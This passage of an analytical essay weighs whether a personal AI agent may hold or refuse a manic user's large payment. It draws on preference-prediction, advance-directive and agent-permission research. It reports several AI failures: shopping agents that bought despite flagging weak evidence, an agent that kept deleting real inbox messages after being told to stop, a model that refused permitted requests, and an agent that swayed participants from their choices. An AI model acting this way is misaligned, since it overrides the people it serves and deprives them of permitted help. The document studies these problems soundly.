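Raw accuracy can also overstate a surrogate's skill when most patients want the same thing. A study of stroke decisions, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but only five patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates identified just one of them. A surrogate who said yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. An agent could likewise score well by predicting that Dana wants to pay her rent and phone bill, yet be unable to predict what she would have chosen on the night of the transfer.

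### A predictor trained on one person

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, gender and other traits. Critics objected that such surveys give little information about the particular patient. Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposes fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on one person's own records.

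The most relevant records would be health records, questionnaires and past treatment decisions. The model could also learn from emails, social media, and purchase and browsing histories. Developers could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. Patients would ideally consent in advance and could exclude anything that no longer reflected them, such as posts from a decade ago. The model would predict which treatment a patient would want, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences were.

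Dana's agent already holds much of this material, but its main evidence would be emails and purchases, which are secondary in the medical proposal. A bigger difference is that Dana's agent would be acting on its own prediction at 3 a.m., whereas Earp's predictor would advise relatives and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) respond to a criticism that the model could fall back on the most common view in its general training data. They reply that whether it does depends on how developers fine-tune it, and that only testing can settle the matter. The fault would be hard to notice in Dana's case. Most people wouldn't send $18,000 to a new venture, so a model that had learned nothing about her would still give an answer that looked sensible.

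Critics also point out that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that people do this in conversations about future care too, and that a model can use other sources. Dana's bank records are harder to edit than her posts, but they don't show why she spent the money.

Other critics think a predictor would have to be much more accurate than relatives to justify its cost and the loss of privacy. Earp and colleagues reply that equal accuracy could be enough, because a predictor is fast, might ease the strain on relatives, and would help patients who have none. This reply is good for a patient in a coma but much weaker for Dana, because the agent would be overriding her own order and no relative is struggling with the decision. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni argues that giving a patient the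 treatment she would have picked is not the same as respecting her autonomy. He defends predictors partly because they could relieve surrogates, but that defense doesn't apply to Dana either.

Earp and colleagues, like Phillips and Wendler, want the model to predict the choice that fits a person's deeper values, not one driven by fear or a passing mood. But the usual test compares predictions with the choices people state, so a model that correctly disregarded a patient's irrational fear would score lower.

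### What the tests have found

Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, later helped build a predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to compare three models that predicted what people over 50 would want after a cardiac arrest. The first used demographic facts, the second added information likely to be in health records, and the third added more about personal preferences. According to Earp and colleagues, average accuracy was at most 70.6%. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* reports that the system did at least as well as the participants' relatives.

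Earp and colleagues are more encouraged by a study from researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues sometimes treat this as 85% accuracy, which overstates it. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that does 85% as well gets about 68% right.

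The highest figure, 86.7% agreement, comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026). In its workshops, 15 people aged 40 or over trained an agent, ACPAgent, to decide for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Participants listed the activities and goals of care they valued, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. For each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing over what to do, they recorded their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases.

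In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then sided with the agent. Without those nine, the agent matched the person's first choice in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75%. A rule that gave everyone the most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers beforehand. So the training may have added very little.

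Perhaps some of the nine understood their own wishes better after reading the agent's reasons. One participant said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". But an agent that talked people out of their choices would also score well on this measure, and could reach 100% if it were persuasive enough. Such an agent would represent Dana badly. Another participant, though, complained that the agent was "just very agreeable" and never challenged him.

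The agent's matches didn't clearly improve with training. It missed the participant's first choice three times in the first scenario, seven in the third and three in the last. But it used only the latest round of answers, and the scenarios differed, so this was a poor test of whether an agent can learn about someone over time.

One man in the workshops said his mother had told him she wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. A better prediction wouldn't have prevented this failure, because he already knew her wish, but a program that had stored it could at least have repeated it correctly.

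### What 70% accuracy would mean for Dana

Whether 70% accuracy is good enough depends on how often Dana, when well, would reject the orders she gives at night. Suppose she gives 100 unusual orders and, when well, would stand by 80 and reject 20. A predictor that is right 70% of the time for both groups would correctly flag 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag 24 of the 80. Nearly two thirds of its flags would be mistaken.

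If she would reject 80 of the 100, the same predictor would object to 56 of those and to 6 of the other 20, so about 90% of its objections would be right. The agent could therefore rely more on the prediction during an episode that Dana's history suggests will go badly, but on an ordinary late night it would do better to ask her.

A prediction can also inform a decision without settling it. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using AI predictions in best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care. They think predictions could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. They call this use a "safe harbour" for developing the technology because it would be valuable even if critics are right that predictions from impersonal data can't support substituted judgment. A best-interests decision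 isn't presented as the patient's own, so whoever makes it can use what similar people want as one piece of evidence.

This use would suit some human surrogates too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported such tools. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Weissglass and colleagues would presumably reply that the tool could still be useful to those five.

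The agent could count a 70% chance that Dana would want to back the venture as a reason to send the money, and weigh it together with her rent and the size of her savings. But an agent that predicts from what similar people do would give less weight to what is unusual about her, and is likely to be wrong about someone who has happily lost money on friends for years.

### Why taste does not settle permission

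Even an agent that could predict Dana's tastes perfectly would need to know which decisions she had left to it. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, study this problem in shopping. In their example, an agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. She would probably like them, but whether the agent may buy them without asking also depends on whether the product information resolves her concern about fit, whether she can return them, how the price compares with what she usually pays, and whether the purchase is urgent.

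Shimizu and colleagues built shopping and hotel-booking cases from real reviews. They started with a case in which everything favored buying, then usually changed one thing at a time, such as by removing the evidence about fit or making the sale final. Fifteen people played the customer in 270 cases and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. Sixteen language models acted as shopping agents in the same kinds of cases, with instructions to complete the purchase and avoid bothering the user.

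Even when everything favored buying, people did not allow an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those 37 they asked the agent to confirm first. They wanted to make the final decision themselves, even though they had no objection to the item.

The models bought much more readily. They went ahead 89% of the time even when told that an item was a poor match for the user's taste. They also bought when the product information was missing or contradictory, and in 60% of those purchases the model had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting. Like the chatbots that recognized distress and still replied badly, these models didn't act on their own correct assessment.

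Explicit limits worked far better. Under permissive instructions, price had little effect on whether the models bought as long as it stayed below the user's stated ceiling. When the price was 20% over the ceiling, they almost never bought. A spending limit that Dana has written down may protect her savings better than the agent's impression that she is careful with money.

A separate, cheaper model also helped. It checked whether the product information addressed the user's concern and, if not, made the agent ask the user. In the test, this stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, the agent asked for confirmation about a quarter as often as under a rule that required it every time. But the check covered only missing evidence, so it wouldn't detect that Dana was buying a well-documented product for a bad reason.

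People disagreed a lot about which purchases an agent should make automatically, so Shimizu and colleagues modeled each person separately. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in other cases, with a median score of 0.79. In hotel booking, these models averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best combination of language model and instruction for each person. In fashion, the averages were 86% and 74%, but people allowed automatic purchases only about a quarter of the time, so an agent that never bought automatically would have been right about 75% of the time.

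The models didn't carry over well from one kind of purchase to another. For the one person who labeled every case, a model trained on fashion answers did badly on hotels, and vice versa. All the participants were role-playing, and nobody answered the same case twice, so the study can't show how consistently a person draws the line. But if the line differs between fashion and hotels, Dana's agent shouldn't assume that her rules for shopping also cover a resignation.

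The distinction between preference and permission also limits when the agent may refuse. Even if it were 95% sure that Dana, when well, would reject the venture, she may never have authorized it to block her payments based on a prediction. She could give that authorization in an advance directive. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while she has capacity. Her approval would make the predicted directive her own instruction.

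### Checking with Dana afterwards

Earp and colleagues concede that any prediction about an incapacitated patient is hard to check, because the patient may die or never regain capacity. Even a patient who recovers may give a different answer from the one she would have given before the illness. They suggest that, where possible, researchers compare predictions with what people say shortly before losing capacity and after recovering it.

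Dana's agent can test its predictions after every episode. A held payment gives the best test, because once she is well she can decide whether to send it without knowing how the venture will turn out. The agent should ask for her answer before revealing its prediction, since the workshop participants sometimes changed their minds after seeing the agent's view. A payment that has already gone through gives weaker evidence, because she may judge the decision by what happened to the money.

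Learning this way could be slow. If an episode produces five disputed payments, the agent would need six to eight episodes to collect the 30 to 40 answers that the shopping models used. It could learn faster by asking her about invented cases while she is well. But she might answer differently about real cases, and she would have to answer separately about payments and messages.

Dana's wishes may change in the meantime. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Nine of the 15 workshop participants revised at least one of their stated preferences within a single session. If Dana rejects in December the agent's prediction of what she would have chosen in June, the agent may have misjudged her, or her wishes may have changed since then.

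### When the records mix well and unwell periods

The agent's records of Dana include her episodes, and her manic behavior can be overrepresented in them. Suppose she is manic on 10% of days and makes five times as many purchases on a manic day as on any other day. About 36% of the purchases in her history would then come from manic days. An agent that learned from all of them equally would overestimate how much risk she likes and might approve the payments it was supposed to question. Depression could distort the records the other way. If she cancels plans and buys almost nothing for two months, the agent may conclude that she has lost interest in her friends.

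Recent records are the riskiest to rely on when a person loses capacity gradually. Earp and colleagues count it as an advantage that a predictor could learn from the past few weeks, when relatives may not have been in touch. Those weeks are probably the best guide to what a patient wanted if she collapsed suddenly, but in Dana's case they may be the three weeks in which she was becoming manic. If so, a model that gave them extra weight would predict that Dana would want to send the $18,000 when well.

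One remedy is to leave out records from the unwell periods, but the agent would first have to identify those periods, and its mistakes could easily confirm its own assumptions. If it treats every burst of spending as a sign of illness, it will discard the evidence that the woman enjoys taking risks when well. The remaining records will make her look cautious, and the agent will predict that she would refuse the venture.

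Dana is in a better position to mark the periods herself once she has recovered. Earp's original proposal gives patients the right to exclude records that no longer reflect them, which would help here. She might exclude the purchases from June but keep the emails in which she planned to see more of her friends, because she still means to. She could also exclude the messages that the agent drafted for her.

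Periods of gradual change would remain difficult. Dana may not know whether the episode had already begun when she first got interested in the venture. The agent could make its prediction twice, once with the doubtful weeks included and once without them. If it predicts both times that she would reject the payment, the uncertain date matters less. If the predictions differ, the answer depends on a question Dana can't settle either, and the agent has little basis for overruling her order.

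## Whether people want to be bound in advance, and whether it helps them

An agent that can't predict what Dana would want could still follow a rule she wrote while she was well. Most arguments about such rules come from philosophers, lawyers and doctors. There is less evidence from the people who would have to live under them, and it is more recent.

### A survey of people with bipolar disorder

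In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed the 20,134 people on its mailing list a questionnaire that asked, among other things, about a "self-binding statement", in which people ask others to respect their care plan even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, report the answers of 932 people with bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77%) thought the statement was a good idea, though about half of them said only "probably". Another 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

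*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports 82% support among the 565 people who explained their answers clearly enough to analyze. Undecided people seldom explained theirs, so this figure leaves most of them out. Hindley and colleagues also report that 69% both liked the idea and wanted to write their plan with a psychiatrist or family doctor.

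All these figures probably overstate the demand. Fewer than 6% of the people on the list completed a questionnaire, and those already interested in planning were more likely to reply. The question didn't mention detention or forced medication. It is also easier to call a plan a good idea than to make one. In the same survey, 88% wanted to make an advance plan if their mental health team would help, but only 36% had ever told anyone or written down what should happen when they became unwell.

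Nearly nine in ten of the supporters who gave reasons said that illness distorts their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time. One respondent, who already gives staff permission to detain them, wrote that this "gives back the power to me."

Among the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half had practical worries, such as changing their mind and forgetting to update the plan. Four in ten thought people's views while ill can still be valid, and just as many objected that self-binding is disrespectful or violates their rights. One opponent enjoys being manic, gets important things done in that state, and expects a psychiatrist would press for treatment anyway. Another has a controlling family and feared being committed to a plan forever.

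People who distrusted health professionals had less than half the odds of wanting a self-binding plan written with a doctor, partly because the measure only counted people who wanted to work with one. A user who distrusts the company behind her agent might be just as reluctant to give the agent power over her savings.

About half of the survey's respondents thought reducing overspending was one of the most important reasons to make a plan. But of the 88 people who had seen their plan used in a crisis, only 23% found it very or extremely helpful against overspending, compared with 44% against harm to relationships. Most existing plans were informal, and hospital staff can't usually stop a bank transfer. An agent might do better, because the payment has to go through it.

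### Living with a directive

The survey respondents were mostly judging the idea of a self-binding directive. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people in the Netherlands who had experience with legally enforceable directives: seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Researchers also held interviews in Germany and focus groups in the UK, where the participants could only imagine having one.

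*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared the findings from the three countries. People in all three hoped for more control, earlier treatment and shorter hospital stays. German professionals worried more than those in the other two countries about instructions that would restrict what they could do, perhaps because German law doesn't let them override an advance directive for the patient's own good.

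Few participants raised the objections common in the philosophical literature, such as doubts about whether a past self can bind a later one. This is only weak evidence against those objections, because the Dutch patients had all chosen to have a directive and were invited through the professionals who treated them, and three of the seven worked in mental health services. Several of the researchers had also published arguments for self-binding.

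The practical complaints are more telling, because they come from people who mostly like directives. Gergel and colleagues infer from their survey that patients expect a clear shift into incapacity, since only 12 of the 565 respondents worried that a directive might take effect while they could still decide. But one Dutch patient, whose directive allows for a bit of excitement, finds it hard to tell when that turns into hypomania, a milder form of mania. In another case, a patient's sister phoned the clinic to warn that the patient was getting ill. Staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Perhaps the survey respondents were picturing a severe episode, whereas a directive has to take effect at the first signs of one.

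A directive can also fail because the staff treating the patient don't have it. One patient's directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the outpatient team told the ward about it a week late. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* proposes digital directives to solve this. Dana's agent could keep her directive itself.

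Very few Dutch patients have written a directive since 2008, and doctors rarely base treatment on one. The people van Melle and colleagues interviewed attributed this to professionals who had never heard of directives or had no time to help with them, and to patients who lacked motivation or insight into their illness. One patient was shocked to learn how long the option had existed.

The legal procedure can also be too slow. According to Scholten and colleagues, getting authorization to treat someone under a directive can take more than four weeks, though the need for treatment can arise within days. Members of the Dutch research team have proposed that a judge decide within 24 hours. Even that would be too late for Dana, whose money could be gone by morning.

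### Trials of plans that do not bind

The randomized trials can't tell us whether binding helps, because most of them tested plans that staff could legally set aside.

Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had been compulsorily admitted in the past year. All had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with full mania, or schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of both illnesses. Half received a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, a trained employee with personal experience of mental distress. The other half learned about directives but were not offered this help. Over the next year, 27.0% of the group offered a peer worker were compulsorily admitted, compared with 39.9% of the comparison group.

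That is a large difference, but it was mostly in whether people were admitted to hospital voluntarily or compulsorily. The share of people admitted did not differ significantly between the group with peer workers (35.7%) and the comparison group (39.9%). Every patient admitted in the comparison group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 admitted in the group with peer workers had only voluntary admissions.

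Enforcing the directives can't explain much of this. Only 107 of the 196 people in the group with peer workers completed a directive, and 29 used theirs in a crisis. It was followed in 22 of those cases. Tinland and colleagues suggest that having a directive made people readier to accept a voluntary admission. Talking to a peer worker may also have helped by itself, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

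*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses, which found that advance plans reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. The 25% figure comes from five trials of plans with no legal force, and its margin of error runs from 7% to 39%. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that shared decision-making, a broader category that includes crisis plans, was only weakly associated with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials.

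Results may depend on who helps with the plan. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014) reports a Dutch trial in which courts ordered the admission of 10% of patients who had made a plan with a clinician, 16% of those who had made one with a patient advocate, and 26% of those with no plan. Nomura and Kanou (2026) argue in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem* that results also depend on how specific a plan is and whether staff can find it. They think it unfair to judge crisis plans by trials that never checked either.

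These trials measure the wrong outcome for P, because they would count a directive as a failure if it got him detained earlier, which is what he wants. Gergel and colleagues also object to judging advance plans only by whether they prevent compulsory treatment. A better trial for P would record whether he kept his home and belongings, and one for Dana's agent would record how much money she lost and what she later thought of the agent's decisions.

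### Who accepts a commitment device, and who gains

Economists have studied binding more directly, though mostly in people who are tempted or overconfident rather than ill. They study commitment devices, which restrict someone's later choices or penalize some of them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 14 studies in which people could accept a penalty for failing to do what they had planned. On average 22% accepted, with a range of 11% to 73% across the studies. That average is far below the 77% of survey respondents who liked self-binding statements, although the two groups faced very different problems.

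Gambling self-exclusion is probably the closest everyday equivalent to what Dana wants from her agent. A gambler asks a casino or betting site to turn them away for a set period, even if they later ask to play. But the exclusion binds only the companies that take part, so a determined gambler can go elsewhere, much as Dana can open her bank's app.

Low take-up matters mainly if the people who declined would have benefited. DiTraglia and colleagues tested this with about 4,500 customers at six branches of a Mexico City pawn lender. Customers borrow against valuables, usually gold, and under the standard contract they can repay at any time within three months. If they don't repay in full, they lose the valuables and anything they have already paid. On average, customers thought they had a 92% chance of getting their valuables back, but 44% of loans ended in default.

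Some customers got the usual contract, others had to pay in three monthly installments with a 2% fee on late payments, and the rest could choose between the two. Compulsory installments reduced defaults by 17.5% and the cost of borrowing by 19%, yet only 11% of customers given the choice picked installments.

The researchers could also work out what installments would have done for people who turned them down. The group with a choice differed from the group with compulsory installments only because 89% of its members kept the flexible contract. Assuming that the offer of a choice has no effect of its own, any difference in average costs between the groups must come from that 89%. Dividing the difference by 0.89 gives the average effect on people who would decline installments. They would have saved 192 pesos on average, slightly more than the average saving for all customers.

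Overconfidence may explain why so many people declined to pay in installments, though DiTraglia and colleagues can't prove it. Someone who is sure of repaying sees little need for a plan that prevents default. The lender also had little reason to encourage installments, which would have reduced its profit by an estimated 12% to 19% per borrower.

Payday borrowers in an American study had the opposite problem. They predicted their own future borrowing fairly well and valued an incentive to borrow less, but the incentive helped them less than they expected. After several episodes, Dana may be more like them, at least in knowing her own habits. Someone who has never had an episode is probably more like the pawnshop customers, and may not sign up for a limit that would help. That isn't a good enough reason to impose one on everybody, because a month without access to savings could do real harm,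 whereas installments cost a punctual borrower very little.

### How strict a device should be

A self-control tool may not work if it is easy to switch off, but people may abandon it if they can't switch it off at all. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) gives digital examples. Apple's Screen Time lets people ignore the limits they have set for themselves, and they often do. Freedom blocks websites with no override, but such strict tools often frustrate people into giving them up. HabitLab users tended to start with difficult settings and gradually move to easier ones.

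Lukoff and colleagues tested a compromise with 46 YouTube users. Each used three versions of an app for a week apiece. One opened on recommended videos, one opened on a search page, and one let them switch between the two. The switchable version generally left people more satisfied, gave them a greater sense of control and fitted their goals better. But a mistake in this study meant an evening spent watching videos, which is much less serious than losing $18,000.

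*Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) reports that app limits can reduce phone use, but their effects depend on users' motivation and compliance. *r/ADHD* (2026) examines an online forum about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One member feared that a blocker would require more self-control than they had, and members also wanted blockers that did not "treat me like a child".

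### Temptation and new information

How strictly an advance commitment should bind people depends on why they change their minds. In 2006 the economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos modeled this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. The person in their model will be tempted to spend too much, but may also learn of a good reason to spend more. Under certain conditions, the best rule is to require a minimum level of saving and let the person decide the rest.

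For example, suppose Dana sets a monthly spending limit while she is well. She thinks she should spend $1,000 in an ordinary month and $3,000 in a month with an emergency, such as a broken boiler. When the month comes, she is tempted to spend $2,000 more than she should. She loses 50 cents of value on each dollar she overspends, since she gets some use from what she buys, and $1.50 on each dollar she needs for an emergency but can't spend.

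| Spending limit | Loss in an ordinary month | Loss in an emergency month | Average loss if 10% of months are emergencies | Average loss if 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $900 | $600 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $300 | $1,200 |

The $1,000 limit is best if fewer than a quarter of months have an emergency. If emergencies are more common, the $3,000 limit is better. The $3,000 limit never hurts Dana in this example, because she never has a good reason to spend more. If she were never tempted to overspend, the only effect of the $1,000 limit would be to leave her short in an emergency.

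A binding limit helps Dana when temptation changes her mind and hurts her when new information does. Mania isn't quite temptation, but the limit also helps if mania makes her spend more than she would endorse when well.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) uses this distinction to study why people say they value privacy but give away their data for very little. People who give in to temptation should be willing to commit themselves in advance, while people who are unsure about the risks should want the freedom to change their minds. In an online experiment that put prices on both options, participants favored flexibility, and Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains their behavior.

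The pawnshop trial is a reason to be careful with that inference. People who don't expect to be tempted will also prefer flexibility, even if a commitment would help them. If Dana refuses a binding limit, she may expect good opportunities at night, or she may not believe she will get ill again. Her past decisions are better evidence than her refusal. If she looks back on ten large late-night payments and still thinks nine were mistakes, a strict limit would have stopped those nine, but also the one she was right to make.

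## How a user could bind an agent in advance

If Dana wants a strict limit on late-night payments, something has to enforce it when she objects. AI companies have begun to let users plan ahead, but they don't yet offer a binding directive.

### What already exists

In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature to ChatGPT for people who may harm themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring later detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact herself. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI hopes they will usually do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message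 that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

The user sets up a trusted contact while well, for use in a crisis, as P would set up his directive. But this is not a Ulysses contract, because she can remove the contact at any time, including during the crisis. ChatGPT warns her before the human review, so she may have time to remove the contact before anyone sends a message. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the removed contact gets a brief notice, and a sister who received one at 3 a.m. might well phone. The feature also covers only self-harm, so Dana could spend all night planning to invest her savings without triggering an alert.

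Many users may not know about Trusted Contact. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) said that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague then opened a new account, and nothing in the setup mentioned it either. When she asked the voice version about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work by voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. By then it is late to set up a tool that depends on planning. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer it to all users before any emergency.

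Spending limits are closer to what Dana needs. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, pairs two documents that a user and an agent's provider could adopt. A contract lists the provider's duties, such as loyalty, care and obedience, and an authorization file sets out what the agent may buy. The example file lets the agent spend up to $200 per purchase, only at approved vendors, and forbids subscriptions that renew automatically. Greenwood put these terms into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and gave it 40 consumer requests. It met the standard on 33 and, in the other seven, refused something the file allowed. For example, it wouldn't look up the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, because it treated a limit on purchases as a limit on everything.

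In these tests the model always gave the user a chance to confirm before it went ahead with a purchase. That protects people from an agent's mistakes but not from their own, since Dana would confirm the transfer.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop and manage accounts for them on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and it was still pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it later that month. The firm points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization.

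In June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published a discussion draft that shows how such a law might treat Dana's transfer. The draft forbids an agent to manage a user's accounts in any way that will cause her reasonably foreseeable harm or is inconsistent with her directions, and she can't waive either protection. Sending the $18,000 might breach the ban on foreseeable harm. Holding it goes against her directions, but an agent that has sent nothing has arguably not managed her account. On that reading, holding the money would be legally safer for the provider. A court could read the draft differently, and it applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers, which may not include Dana's bank.

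### What the directive covers

Dana's directive first needs to list the actions it governs. Actions that are hard to reverse are the obvious candidates. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives sent messages, submitted forms and completed payments as examples. These cover all three of her instructions.

She should describe them exactly, because people disagree about vaguer standards. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer-science students read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask for approval, request missing information or refuse. On the simpler question of whether it should act, their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent would probably do no better at guessing what Dana meant by "large". She could write "more than $2,000 in 24 hours, to anyone I haven't paid before". The 24-hour period matters because an agent limited to $200 per purchase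 could still spend $18,000 in 90 purchases.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing agents through clauses written in advance, but concedes that a clause can omit something that later turns out to matter. For cases she doesn't foresee, such as the resignation, Dana could add to her exact rules a general clause for actions that are hard to undo. The agent would then have to judge whether an action is hard to undo, but it wouldn't have to judge her state of mind.

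The rule also needs enforcement, and a sentence in the agent's instructions is a weak safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", after which it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the parties write their agreement as precise formal statements and the agent must supply a mathematical proof that each action complies before taking it. A separate program checks the proof, so persuading the agent doesn't get Dana past the check. The program can easily check that $18,000 is more than $2,000, but it can't check that she is manic unless someone supplies that as a fact, which is a good reason to write rules about amounts, hours and recipients.

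### A power of attorney that never took effect

The trigger is the condition that brings a directive into force, and a badly chosen one can make the directive useless. Some people sign a "springing" power of attorney, which takes effect only when a specified event occurs, usually incapacity. *Understanding the Importance of POA Docs* (Beck and Davidson, 2025) explains that this lets them keep control of their affairs until then.

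Linda Owen Miller signed a power of attorney in Kentucky in 2015. It would take effect "only upon my disability as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". On December 6, 2017, her attorney used it to create a trust that named Marcy Doolin as beneficiary. Miller was judged disabled the next day, and a court declared her wholly unable to manage her finances. Other doctors had also described her as disabled. But after she died, nobody could produce a written confirmation from her personal physician, Dr. Francis Weinstock. In *Doolin v. Owen* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky agreed with the trial court that the power had never taken effect and the trust was void. Miller seems to have signed a less strict version in 2016, but her attorney had relied on the 2015 document.

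Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* attributes the outcome to a condition so narrow that nobody could meet it. The opinion doesn't say the condition was impossible to meet, and a letter from Dr. Weinstock might have met it. But a similar condition wouldn't work for Dana, whose psychiatrist is asleep at 3 a.m.

The strict trigger did have a purpose. It prevented anyone from using this power to set up a trust with Miller's property until a doctor she had chosen agreed. That precaution is sensible for such a drastic step, but it would be absurd for delaying a payment overnight. A directive can set different triggers for different responses. The amount of a payment alone could trigger a short hold, without anyone's confirmation.

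For a longer hold, someone other than the agent should confirm that Dana is unwell. Because she is enrolled, an illustrative detector's flags would be right 91% of the time, compared with the 6% expected among users in general, but they would still indicate illness rather than incapacity. She could name her sister and her psychiatrist and let either of them act, so the directive would still work if one couldn't be reached. Like a Trusted Contact, each should agree to the role beforehand. Gergel and Owen would keep relatives out of enforcing a psychiatric directive, so her sister's confirmation should be valid for only a few days.

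### What the agent may do

Once the trigger occurs, the agent could ask Dana again, hold the action, refuse it or notify someone.

People tend to prefer being asked before an agent acts, but being asked may protect them poorly. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve each action, and some had a model review the actions. The others wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than either of the other groups, about 20 percentage points less than the people asked about every action. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went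 ahead under standing rules.

Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show that writing rules caused the difference. But it does show that an "ask" rule offers little protection. The agent had thought of those actions, but the transfer is Dana's own idea, so she is even more likely to approve it.

A hold delays the decision but leaves it with Dana, while a refusal takes it away until she recovers or someone releases the money. Notifying her sister can be more serious than either, because Dana can still make a held payment tomorrow but can't unsend an email saying that she seems manic. If she allows notifications, she should approve the wording while she is well, such as "Dana asked me to let you know that she may need a call."

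### How sure the agent has to be

Let *p* be the probability that Dana has lost the capacity to make this decision, *L* what she loses if the agent obeys her in that state, and *c* the cost of intervening when she had capacity after all. Obeying costs *pL* on average, and intervening costs (1 − *p*)*c*. The agent should therefore intervene when

*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

This resembles the earlier comparison under best interests, except that *p* is now the chance that Dana lacks the capacity to decide, rather than the chance that the transfer is a mistake, because she is free to make mistakes if she has capacity.

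Suppose *L* is the full $18,000. The costs of intervening in the table are only illustrations, and include how much Dana would resent it.

| Response | Cost if she had capacity (*c*) | Justified if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| One-day hold | $200 | 1.1% |
| Three-day hold | $600 | 3.2% |
| Two-week hold | $3,000 | 14% |
| Refusal | $9,000 | 33% |

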